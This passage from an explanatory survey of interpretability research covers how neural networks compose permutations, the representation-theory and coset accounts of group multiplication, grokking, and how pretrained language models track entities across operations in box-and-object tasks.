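On S3, a model that has computed the parity up to every position has completed the first half of the parallel method and could finish with one sum. The patching results suggest that the models combine stretches of the sequence instead, so training evidently doesn't always find the solution with the fewest steps.

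### How far does each layer reach?

As Li and colleagues acknowledge, all of these patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of a method. For example, a prefix that grows roughly exponentially shows that the model combines longer and longer stretches, but not that each layer combines exactly two of them.

Later results suggest that the number varies. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to give the running result at every position for A5, a group in which every permutation is even, so parity doesn't help. It measured how many positions from the start the model tracked with at least 90% accuracy.

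| Layers | Positions tracked | One doubling per layer would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 16 |
| 8 | about 110 | 256 |

The smaller models do better than strict pairing allows. Attention can read from several earlier positions at once, so a layer may well combine three or more stretches. The eight-layer models fall short of the doubling rule, but the comparison covers inputs of at most 128 permutations, so it may understate the length they can handle. The transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal trained on A5 needed almost five extra layers for each doubling. In all of these cases, the growth in manageable length with depth fits the associative algorithm, but the rate seems to depend heavily on the training.

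There is also a theoretical reason to expect some form of grouping. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) shows that two-layer networks without attention need exponentially more neurons as the sequence gets longer, while deeper networks can avoid this by composing neighbouring pairs. The paper proves that these solutions exist but does not prove that training finds them.

The associative algorithm itself doesn't seem to cause the sudden drop in accuracy beyond the training length. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes a network with the grouping built in, where a small transformer combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence. On S5, its error stayed very low on sequences much longer than those in training, unlike GPT-2's or Mamba's. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers and has to learn the combining step separately in each one. Training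 on sequences of 100 permutations doesn't reward it for learning an extra combining step that it would need only for 200.

### Models that never get past the parity

Zhang and Li pose the most serious challenge to the idea that transformers reliably learn one of the two algorithms. They trained transformers from scratch on sequences of 100 permutations and other reversible operations, with the right answer given at every position, much as Li and colleagues did. Most of their models were much smaller than Li and colleagues' models, with four layers and about 3 million weights. These models tracked the exact state only for a short stretch at the start of the sequence. After that, they could narrow the state down to a class of possibilities but not identify it.

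On S3, the class is the parity, which leaves three possible states, and the models chose the right one about a third of the time. Parity leaves 12 states on S4 and 60 on S5, and the models were right about one time in 12 and one time in 60. The results for A4, the 12 even permutations of four objects, show that the class can be something other than parity. All 12 have the same parity, but a different kind of count divides them into three classes of four. At positions 17 to 100, one model chose the right class 99.96% of the time and the right state 24.98% of the time, and it gave the four states in the class almost exactly equal probabilities. On A5, where no such count exists, the models did no better than chance.

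Shuffling the earlier permutations hardly changed the models' predictions at these later positions. Zhang and Li prove that a model that ignores order cannot do much better than this on long random sequences. The models therefore seem to track the order of events for a while and then only count them.

He and colleagues found the same thing on S5. Without writing out intermediate steps, some of their models learned only the parity and were right one time in 60, while others did no better than guessing, which is right one time in 120.

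This looks like the first phase of training in the parity-associative models, in which the model gets parity right everywhere but the state right only near the beginning. These smaller models apparently don't get past that phase, although Pythia-160M does. More training isn't enough to change this, since one model still tracked only nine permutations exactly after five million training steps on S4. At later positions, its accuracy within the right class was still about one in 12. Depth can't be the whole reason, because S4 can be solved with a fixed number of layers. Zhang and Li found that the corrections from different training examples largely cancel out once a model treats all states in a class alike, which could leave it with little to learn from. But adjusting these corrections in several ways never increased the number of permutations the model tracked exactly, so the cause is still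 unknown.

With a different training set-up, however, five of 21 transformers learned a finer classification that depends on the order of the permutations. One S4 model could narrow the state down to four possibilities instead of 12. It did this almost perfectly for 20 permutations and 72% of the time at position 100.

Recurrent networks passed through different stages from transformers, which is good indirect evidence that transformers combine stretches of the sequence. On A5, six recurrent networks went through a stage in which they tracked the positions of two of the five objects but not the arrangement of the other three. When Zhang and Li copied the part of the memory that encodes these positions from one sequence into another, between 90.0% and 99.9% of predictions over the next 50 steps matched the copied positions.

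This partial knowledge is easy to update one event at a time. If the key is in place 2 and the next event moves whatever is in place 2 to place 4, the key is then in place 4. But partial knowledge isn't enough for combining stretches. Suppose a model's summary of the second half of a sequence covers only objects that start in places 1 and 2. If the first half has moved the key to place 5, the summary doesn't include where the key goes next. Zhang and Li never found this kind of partial knowledge in a standard transformer, which is what we would expect if transformers compose stretches and recurrent networks update a state. They report this as an observation and don't claim that the architecture rules out partial knowledge. It did appear once in a transformer modified to feed its own activations back in from earlier positions.

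### From symbols to sentences

Li and colleagues trained their models to output the state at every step, but ordinary text almost never provides the state that often. *Learning State-Tracking from Code* turns permutations into code that changes variables and occasionally prints them, so that a model can learn from next-token prediction alone. Transformers still failed at the task, while recurrent networks capable of tracking permutations did well. Transformers that succeed when trained on the state at every step may therefore not learn either algorithm from ordinary data.

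In the published version of their study, Li and colleagues also trained Pythia models on S3 problems written in English, such as "Swap positions 2 and 3. Rotate the last item to the front." The models had to give the final state at the last full stop. Both a pretrained model and one trained from scratch showed signs of combining stretches of the sequence. The pretrained model resembled the parity-associative models, and parity became readable well before the state. In the model trained from scratch, the two became readable together, which suggests an associative method, though perhaps not exactly the one found with symbols.

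This is the reverse of what Pythia models tended to do with symbols, where pretraining favoured the associative algorithm. The comparison included only one model of each kind, so the reversal may be chance, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model uses the same method for sentences as for symbols. The pretrained model also found the state in much earlier layers than the other model did. The researchers suspect that it used what it had already learned about language, and perhaps about tracking states.

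These models were trained specifically to compose permutations, and Li and colleagues don't claim that language models use either algorithm when they read ordinary text. Tang and colleagues report that pretrained models reading about changing situations instead collect the relevant facts at the end. According to MIT, Li's team plans to use code and stories to test models that haven't had this special training.

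## How does a network combine just two permutations?

Whatever method a network uses on a long sequence, it has to combine two permutations at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas did not work out how their transformers do this. Other researchers have studied this step by itself, by training a small network to take two permutations and output the single permutation they make together.

S5 has 120 members, so there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs, few enough for a network to memorise all the answers. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on 40% of the pairs and tested it on the other 8,640. A network that had only memorised the training answers would have to guess on these and would get about one in 120 right, so the test can detect memorisation.

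### Grokking

The network quickly learned its training pairs but at first failed on the others. After tens of thousands more passes through the same data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly rose to almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

Chughtai and colleagues used their theory of the final mechanism, described below, to track how the network changed during training. They measured how well the network did with only the activations that the mechanism uses, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. During the first 2,000 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Until about pass 87,000, its answers on those pairs depended increasingly on the general mechanism, while its error on unseen pairs stayed high. Between passes 87,000 and 120,000, it lost the memorised solution and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Chughtai and colleagues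 attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the general mechanism performs as well as memorisation with smaller weights.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation for grokking in general. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) cite a network that grokked a different task without weight decay, even though its weights were growing. Their own study includes S5 and assumes no particular mechanism. They divide a network into the layers that produce its final activations, which they call the representation, and the last layer, or readout, which turns those activations into scores for the possible answers.

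Each answer in S5 is correct for 120 pairs. Chou and colleagues grouped the activations by answer and estimated how many randomly chosen dimensions were enough to keep the groups separable, with a lower number meaning a better representation. In a network trained on 6,000 pairs, this number fell gradually from the start of training, long before the jump. Across the three tasks and two types of network they studied, roughly 5% to 50% of the improvement on unseen inputs came before the jump.

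Meanwhile, the readout was learning in a direction that favoured the training pairs. This bias peaked around the time the network got all of those pairs right, and faded as grokking finished. The bias was much smaller in networks that did not grok, but they were trained on 75% of the pairs and differed in several other settings, so the comparison doesn't establish that the bias causes the delay. Still, two different measurements indicate that the sudden jump follows a long period of gradual change.

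### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer. To see why this works, take S3 and give each permutation a table with a 1 in row i and column j if it moves the object in place i to place j. Multiplying two such tables composes the permutations:

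```
 213         132         312

0 1 0       1 0 0       0 0 1
1 0 0   ×   0 0 1   =   1 0 0
0 0 1       0 1 0       0 1 0
```

The network then scores each candidate answer c. Let a and b be the two inputs, and let c⁻¹ be the permutation that undoes c. The score is the trace of the matrix for abc⁻¹, the sum of the entries on its diagonal. If c is correct, undoing it returns every object to its place, so the diagonal entries are all 1 and the trace is 3. If c is wrong, the trace is the number of objects that c still sends to the right place.

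| Candidate | 312 | 123 | 231 | 213 | 132 | 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of the 3×3 matrix | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace of the 2×2 matrix | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 3×3 matrices are partly redundant because they all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing this direction leaves 2×2 matrices and lowers every trace by 1. These smaller matrices are the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. A rotation by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, which is 2 for no rotation and −1 for a third of a turn either way. Every reflection has trace 0.

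Mathematicians call a set of matrices that multiply in the same way as the permutations a representation, and they call the trace its character, written χ. The correct answer has the highest score in any representation. Repeating a permutation g often enough returns everything to its starting place, so some power of its matrix is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The eigenvalues of the matrix must therefore be numbers of size 1, possibly complex. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so for a d×d matrix

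χ(g) ≤ d,

and the two are equal only if every eigenvalue is 1, which makes the matrix the identity. The correct answer is the only one with the top score if no two permutations share a matrix. Parity is a representation that fails this condition. Its matrices are the single numbers +1 and −1, so every candidate with the right parity gets the same score.

For S5, removing the redundant direction leaves 4×4 matrices, known as the standard representation. The network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely used this representation and parity. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with this approximation cut the error on unseen pairs by 70%. The network's input vectors used only 17 dimensions, 16 for the entries of the 4×4 matrix and one for parity. Removing the product matrix from the hidden layer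 made the network do worse than guessing, but removing the matrices of the two inputs made no difference.

So the network does memorise the matrix for each permutation. But it stores 120 matrices for each input position, far less than a table of 14,400 answers.

This account does not fully explain how the network multiplies. Neurons add their inputs and apply ReLU, so they can't directly multiply two numbers. A few neurons are enough if both numbers are always +1 or −1, as with the colours of Othello discs, and Chughtai and colleagues found neurons that multiply parities this way. They expected the network to multiply 4×4 matrices similarly, but they did not trace the calculation. They could recover the product matrix almost exactly from the hidden layer, so the network evidently does compute it.

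### Sorting permutations into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for S5 and S6 and reached a different conclusion about the mechanism. They argue that neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets.

Start with a subgroup, a set of permutations that contains the result of combining any of its members. In S3, 123 and 132 form a subgroup because they are the two permutations that leave the object in place 1 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. If 213 comes after each of the two members, the results are 213 and 231, which both move the object in place 1 to place 2. If 213 comes first, the results are 213 and 312, which both bring the object in place 2 to place 1. The order therefore gives two ways to sort S3:

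| Place | Permutations that move the object in place 1 there | Permutations that bring an object from there to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, 132 | 123, 132 |
| 2 | 213, 231 | 213, 312 |
| 3 | 312, 321 | 231, 321 |

Neurons can use these sets to work out where an object ends up. Suppose the question is whether the object in place 1 ends in place 3. Let i be the place where the first permutation sends it, and let j be the place from which the second permutation moves an object to place 3. The answer is yes exactly when i = j, and two neurons can check this:

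ReLU(i − j) + ReLU(j − i) = |i − j|.

For 213 followed by 132, both i and j are 2, so the neurons don't fire, and the result must begin with 3. If they had fired, the last layer could have lowered the scores of 312 and 321, the candidates that begin with 3. S3 has nine such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places. Together, they lower the score of every candidate except the correct one. S5 has 25 tests, and the neuron that Stander and colleagues use as an example there has the five input values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

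Their evidence comes from the inputs to the neurons before ReLU. These could take up to 120 different values for each of the two permutations, but almost every neuron had only a few, and the permutations that shared a value formed a coset of some subgroup. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues report similar results for the rotations and reflections of regular polygons, although some of the sets they found are only approximately cosets.

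### One network, two descriptions

The two accounts are much closer than the dispute suggests. In the 3×3 matrices above, the entry in row 1 and column 3 is 1 for 312 and 321 and 0 for every other permutation, so it tests whether a permutation belongs to one particular coset. The trace counts how many of these tests the candidate and the true answer both pass. One researcher can therefore find matrix entries in a network's activations while another finds cosets in the same network.

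The agreement extends to less obvious subgroups. The first cosets that Stander and colleagues noticed came from a subgroup of S5 with 20 members, which divides the 120 permutations into six cosets. Each permutation rearranges these six cosets, so it can be written as a 6×6 matrix, or as a 5×5 matrix without the redundant direction. Chughtai and colleagues found that some of their networks use five-dimensional representations. They also noticed that a network's input vectors clustered into cosets of a subgroup with 12 members, but they weren't sure this was meaningful.

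The accounts differ about what individual neurons do. If a neuron could use any weighted sum of matrix entries, its input would usually take many different values. Neurons whose inputs take only a few values therefore support the coset account of the hidden layer, even though the traces describe the network's final scores well.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that connects the two. The matrices in the network rearrange a small set of vectors, B. For S3, B could be the three corners of an equilateral triangle, and for the standard representation of S5, it is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron measures where one of these vectors lands along a fixed direction v. In S5 the vector can land in only five places, so the neuron's input from either permutation can take only five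 values, one for each coset. The direction v supplies the numbers that stand for places 1, 2 and 3 in the example above.

Adding up the neurons gives a candidate c the score

f(c) = −Σ uᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)w · ReLU(vᵀ(u − w)),

where the sum covers all pairs of vectors u and w in B, and ρ gives the matrix for a permutation. If c is correct, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ changes nothing, and the product uᵀw is largest when u and w are the same vector. In exactly those cases, the ReLU term is zero, so the largest deductions disappear. Wrong candidates move some vectors onto others and lose points for it. The formula depends on the inputs and the candidate only through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which explains why the network can handle pairs it has never seen.

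Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with a program that uses them to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should allow a similar figure to be calculated with less work. Their program was three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their S5 networks. With only the earlier explanations, they couldn't guarantee anything useful. For the networks that pass, the 95% guarantee is unusually strong evidence that the explanations are right. For the other 55%, the explanations may be incomplete, or the program's estimates may be too cautious.

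### From pairs to sequences

*Sequential Group Composition* applies the representation account to sequences of k permutations. It proves that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn one representation at a time, and that the error falls sharply after each one. The proof assumes training on every possible sequence and neurons that compute a polynomial instead of ReLU.

The order depends on how the inputs are encoded. If every permutation has its own input symbol, the network next learns the representation with the largest value of

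d^(−(k − 1)/2),

where d is the size of its matrices, so small matrices come first. For pairs of permutations in S5, parity has twice the value of the standard representation, which in turn is only about 12% ahead of the five-dimensional ones. For sequences of ten, these ratios grow to 512 and about 2.7. The paper gives this as the reason why Chughtai and colleagues, who studied only pairs, found no strict order. Over 50 training runs, their networks consistently learned parity early, but which other representations they learned varied. The formula doesn't explain why those networks preferred one of the two four-dimensional representations to the other, since it gives both the same value.

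The theory also shows why a shallow network is so inefficient on long sequences. It has to multiply k quantities at once using neurons that can only add their inputs and raise the sum to a power. For two quantities, this is easy:

xy = ¼ [(x + y)² − (x − y)²].

Each further quantity doubles the number of combinations of plus and minus signs. The paper shows that a two-layer network can solve the task exactly if its number of neurons is at least

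(k + 1) 2ᵏ Σ dᵏ⁺¹,

where the sum covers every representation that can't be split into smaller ones, except the trivial one that turns every permutation into the number 1. S3 has two of these, with d = 1 and d = 2. The formula gives 108 neurons for two permutations, 2,640 for four and about 1.2 million for eight. A cleverer construction might need fewer, but the paper proves that exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

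A deeper network can reuse the solution for pairs. Composing eight permutations with the associative algorithm takes seven copies of the 108-neuron network, or 756 neurons. A recurrent network can instead use one copy seven times.

The paper gives partial evidence that training can find the recurrent solution. Recurrent networks learned the representations one at a time, and their weights mostly kept different representations separate, as in the construction. But that experiment used a group in which the order of operations doesn't matter, so it provides little evidence about S5.

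Cosets may also be relevant to the parity-associative models that Li, Guo and Andreas found. The pairing given earlier for S3 groups 123 with 213. The two permutations in each pair have the same last digit, so the complement is a coset that records where the object in place 3 goes. Neurons like the ones above might help update this record, but it is unknown whether the trained transformers contain them.

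### Updates that cannot be undone

The trace test works only if every candidate answer can be undone. This is always true of permutations, but not of many other changes to a world state. After a program runs `x = 4`, for example, the old value of x can't be recovered from the new state.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues studied a milder version of this problem in *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), multiplication in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. When that number is 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so no operation can recover the first number from the result. They propose that a transformer sorts numbers by the largest factor they share with 15 and then applies the trace test within each class. The numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form one class, in which multiplying by 6 leaves every number unchanged. Since 12 × 3 gives 6, multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 12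 within this class.

This account explained a large part of the scores in a one-layer transformer trained on remainders after division by 165. But Chen and colleagues chose numbers for which every class has its own inverses. Overwriting a variable may leave no reversible part, and *Sequential Group Composition* leaves such resets to future work.

Both accounts also assume a finite set of operations, with a separate input symbol for each. In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on the symmetries of an endless tiling of triangles, written as sequences of three basic reflections. There are infinitely many of these symmetries, so the network can't store a matrix for each. It only had to predict which reflections could come first, or last, in a shortest sequence with the same effect, which is easier than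 finding the combined symmetry. When the researchers wrote every symmetry in a standard form, the network was almost always right on sequences of up to 36 reflections, but with random sequences its accuracy began to fall at length five. They studied its attention patterns but didn't extract a circuit, so it isn't known whether the network used anything like matrices or cosets.

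## Do pretrained language models update a state as they read?

Transformers can learn to compose permutations when trained to do so. Pretrained language models, however, learn from ordinary text and code, where changes of state are only one of many things to predict. Text also gives objects names, which a model can look up later. When reading about the contents of several boxes, a model could update its record of every box after each sentence, or it could work out the contents of one box only when asked about it. Most of the evidence so far suggests that pretrained models do the latter.

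### Beakers and adventure games

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for a representation of the state in BART and T5, two transformers pretrained on text. They fine-tuned the models on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts describe the coloured liquids in a row of beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts are transcripts of a simple adventure game with rooms, containers and keys. They then trained linear probes to predict the facts that held at the end of each text.

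For T5, the probe got every fact right for 75.5% of the beakers in Alchemy and 96.9% of the entities in TextWorld. It got the whole state right in 14.3% of Alchemy texts and 53.8% of TextWorld texts. Most of this accuracy came from pretraining, since the probe still got 74.1% of beakers and 94.3% of TextWorld entities right when T5 had not been fine-tuned.

The Alchemy result is less impressive than it looks, because assuming that no beaker ever changes is right for 62.7% of beakers. With that as the floor, the normalised score introduced earlier is

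(75.5 − 62.7) / (100 − 62.7) ≈ 0.34,

so the probe recovers only about a third of what the assumption misses. Kim and Schuster objected that most of the reported accuracy came from such trivial cases, according to Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested a model's predictions in Alchemy instead of its activations, and reports results contrary to those of the probing study.

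The editing experiment is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took two texts that opened with the same description. The first ended with an instruction to empty the first beaker, and the second with an instruction to empty the second beaker. They ran the model on both, then replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker with those from the second text. Both beakers should be empty in this combination, which no real text had produced. With the edit, 75.4% of T5's continuations made sense for two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. The model evidently uses some of the information that the probe finds.

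However, these results don't show that the models update a state as they read. The Alchemy probe found a beaker's final contents in the activations for its opening description. That is possible because BART and T5 have an encoder, which processes the whole input at once, so each position can draw on both earlier and later text. In GPT, Llama and most other current language models, each position can draw only on earlier text, so the activations for an opening description can't reflect later events.

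### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task to exclude the trivial cases. As *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* describes it, the model reads the contents of seven boxes, then 1 to 12 operations that change the contents, and has to state what every box contains. The researchers score boxes separately by how many operations affected them and compare the results with a strong random baseline.

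Kim and Schuster tested Flan-T5, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and only the GPT-3.5 models, which were pretrained on large amounts of code, could track the boxes. They concluded that language models can learn the skill but do not show it after pretraining on text alone. The follow-up study found the skill in smaller open models trained on a lot of code. According to Drożdż and Heilbron's summary, a 13-billion-weight model needed 500 billion extra tokens of code, and a 7-billion-weight model needed 2 trillion.

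Researchers who studied how models find their answers began with an easier problem, in which nothing changes.

### How a model finds the right object

A model that reads "the apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1" has to track which object goes with which box, a task researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt found that models do this with binding IDs, as Oh and Demberg (2026) explain in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. A binding ID is a vector that the model adds to the activations for both a box and its object, with a different vector for each pair. The IDs follow the order the pairs appear in the text.

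Prakash and colleagues traced how a model uses this order to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Tang and colleagues describe four groups of attention heads, which work in this order:

1. At the first mention of Box 1, heads in early layers attend to the phrase about the peach and record the peach's place in the order.
2. At "1" in the question, heads in the middle layers look back to that first mention and copy the place.
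3. At the last word, "the", other heads in the middle layers fetch the place from the "1" just before it.
4. Heads in later layers use the place to find the word "peach" and raise its score.

Prakash and colleagues later called this kind of retrieval a lookback. The object's identity stays at its original position in the text until the last step. Before then, the model passes along only information about where to find it.

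Tang and colleagues cite a finding by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger that models combine at least three mechanisms to bind an object to its box, and that the importance of each varies with the context. The mechanism based on order is strongest near the beginning and end of a list and somewhat blurred, so it also favours the neighbours of the right object. Tang and colleagues saw signs of this blurring too. When they erased information from the activation for an object that had just gone into a box, the model's wrong answers were mostly objects next to the right one.

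### Does a record of all the boxes exist?

Tang and colleagues then studied texts in which operations put a new object into a box, remove an object, or move an object to another box. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights and extra training on code, and repeated the main probing experiments on Llama-3.1-70B.

Each text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", and the probes read the activation at the final "the". One set of linear probes predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. Another predicted only whether each object was in the box named in that sentence. Because most of the 100 objects never appear in a given text, the researchers scored the probes only on the objects that do.

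On CodeLlama, the probes for all seven boxes stayed below 0.3 accuracy, where chance is about 0.12. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9. Probes could also detect which objects the text had mentioned, so the activation contained some information about the other boxes' objects, but a linear probe could not recover which box each object was in.

The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the probes read the queried box. Each object has only about a one in seven chance of being in that box, so always answering "no" would be right about 86% of the time. According to an appendix, 57% of the objects that the probes placed in the queried box were there (precision), and the probes found 63% of the objects that were there (recall), which gives an F1 score of about 0.60. Tang and colleagues also probed the box numbers in the operation sentences, where a model that updated as it read might store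 a box's new contents. Accuracy was almost the same, at 88%, but precision was only 13% and recall 29%, for an F1 of about 0.18. The probes therefore read a box's contents much better once the question names the box.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports a similar pattern on the boxes task. Probes decoded an object's initial location with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but its final location with an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29.

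A model that works out a box's contents only after reading the question could still apply the changes to that box in order, one per layer. The box's earlier contents should then be easiest to decode from earlier layers, and its final contents from later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such progression. Probes for earlier contents were most accurate at about the same layers as probes for the final contents, though their accuracy was lower, as we would expect if they were detecting objects that the two states share. The researchers conclude that the model collects the relevant facts from the whole text in parallel.

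This evidence has some weak points. The probes at the operation sentences read only the last layer, so they might miss a record kept in the middle layers. All of the probes were linear, and the Othello studies showed that a linear probe can miss a board the model does represent if the probe's labels don't match the model's own. CodeLlama was also bad at the task in the format used for probing, which included no worked examples. For boxes that weren't empty, it named the exact contents only 2% to 29% of the time, depending on how many operations affected the box. Given that accuracy, its lack of a readable record of all seven boxes isn't surprising.

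Llama-3.1-70B did better, answering 26% to 56% correctly in the same format, and its probes showed the same pattern. The comparison of layers also used only texts that the models had answered correctly. But with two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B answered 57% to 91% correctly, and the researchers did not run these probes in that format. They report that worked examples may change the mechanism in some models.

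### Why not compose the updates?

By contrast, the transformers that Li, Guo and Andreas trained on permutations do show a progression through the layers, with later layers combining longer stretches of the sequence. Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording explains the difference. The operations in their task name the objects they affect, as in "Put the watch into Box 1", so a model can do much of the task by retrieval, whereas a permutation names no objects.

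Oh and Demberg's texts partly test this explanation, because they include an instruction that doesn't name the objects, such as "Swap the items of Box S and Box R." Suppose Box R held a rabbit and Box S a sock. A model that updated its state as it read the instruction would then bind the sock to Box R. Without updating, a model could leave both bindings unchanged and look up Box S when asked about Box R.

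They tested four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families with activation patching. The information that identified the sock went from the sock's first mention to the answer without passing through the boxes in the swap sentence. Patching the full stop after the swap sentence had a limited effect, and only on the box in the question. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, whichever box the question was about. The models therefore seem to record that a swap has happened and apply it when they retrieve the answer.

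Oh and Demberg found that 38 of Gemma-2-9B's 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object from the candidates 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position and attends most to the best match. When Oh and Demberg changed the binding ID in the query for some of these 38 heads, the heads switched to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change of the same size. When they changed the IDs in the query and the keys together, so that the original pair matched again, the heads switched in 12% of cases.

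We would expect this if the heads match IDs. In the two Llama models, changing the query had little effect and the combined change did not cancel out, so it is less clear how the heads work there.

The swap results show that retrieval doesn't depend on the instructions naming the objects. But a single swap is easy to apply at the end, because the model only has to exchange one box for another. With several swaps that share boxes, it would have to apply them in the right order, which is the permutation task. Oh and Demberg tried more boxes and an extra swap as a distraction but left chains of swaps to future work, so we don't know whether a pretrained model would compose the swaps across its layers or fail.

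### Removing an object from every box

When an operation puts an object into a box, CodeLlama retrieves that object in much the same way as it retrieves one from the opening description. Removal is harder to explain, because the model has to avoid naming an object that it would otherwise retrieve.

Tang and colleagues measured how an object's score changes when they add a sentence that removes the object. The added sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the removed object's score least, so that object fell in the ranking. This also happened, though more weakly, when the sentence removed the object from a different box from the one in the question.

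The researchers then trained probes to classify each pairing of an object with a box as "never there", "there" or "removed". In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal both at "jar" and at "2". Tang and colleagues call this signal a "remove tag". To find out which tag matters, they erased the information that the probes relied on. When they erased it at "jar" in an early layer, the model included the jar in its answer again. Erasing it at "2" had no such effect in any layer.

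The probe's success here is little evidence of what the model uses. The activation at "2" contains the correct fact, that the jar is gone from Box 2, but the model relies on the tag at "jar", which seems to suppress the jar in every box. The ordinary boxes task can't reveal this because each object exists only once, so a jar removed from Box 2 isn't in any other box either.

Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that models would fail on three kinds of text that the original task leaves out:

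- **A removal from the wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. The hat should stay in Box 3.
- **Two objects with the same name.** Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
- **An object that comes back.** The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

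The researchers wrote 300 texts of each kind. A failure means that the model left out the object that should have been in its answer. The researchers then erased the tag in the failed cases and counted how often the model included the object. The table shows the result for the layer where erasing the tag worked best.

| Kind of text | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
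|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two objects with the same name | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| An object that comes back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The texts with two pills are the fairest test because their meaning is clear. A text that removes a hat from a box that never held it contradicts itself, and a reader might well guess that the writer meant the hat in Box 3. Both models still fail often on the two-pill texts. The failure rates alone could reflect general weakness at the task, especially for CodeLlama, but erasing the tag repairs about three quarters of these failures in both models, which is good evidence that the tag causes most of them.

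The texts in which an object comes back fit the theory less well. Llama-3.1-70B got 99% of them right, although a tag that suppressed the peach everywhere, whatever happened next, should have made it fail. So the larger model must have some way to let a later sentence override an earlier one. Erasing the tag fixed 50% of its failures, but that means very little because it failed on only about three texts. CodeLlama failed often, but erasing the tag fixed only a quarter of its failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that these texts also require the model to put the operations in the right order, which erasing a tag can't do.

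Moving an object raises a similar puzzle. According to Tang and colleagues, when an apple moves from Box 0 to Box 1, the model tags it as removed and also as present in Box 1. If the remove tag suppresses the apple everywhere, the other tag has to outweigh it when the question is about Box 1. The researchers did not find the circuit that connects the remove tag to the answer, so it is unknown how the model resolves such conflicts.

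### Stories and small models

The boxes task may also make small models look worse than they are. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which a character tidying a room moves objects between containers such as a drawer, a bag and a box. They asked where an object ended up, rather than what a container held as in the boxes task. For models without instruction tuning, they compared the probabilities of two continuations, one in which the character takes the object from the right container and one in which the character takes it from a wrong one, so guessing is right half the time.

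Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million weights to 89.6% at 12 billion. People choosing between answers under time pressure averaged 79.3%, a level Pythia reportedly reached at 410 million weights. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right, even in the most complicated stories. Replacing the objects with made-up words or absurd ones, such as a cathedral in a drawer, changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models weren't relying only on which things usually go in which containers.

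But the stories are a much easier test of updating than the boxes task. In the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron give, the answer is always the container named in the last sentence that puts or moves the object. A model could find that sentence and copy the container's name without representing any intermediate state. In the simplest stories, the object has only been in one container, so there is nothing to update. Drożdż and Heilbron make no claim about the mechanism, and their results are what we would expect from models that are good at retrieval.

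Their results also don't show whether tracking requires training on code. Pythia's training data includes some code, but far less than earlier work suggested was necessary. Code may matter mainly for tasks that resemble programs, such as the boxes task.

### Plans and programs

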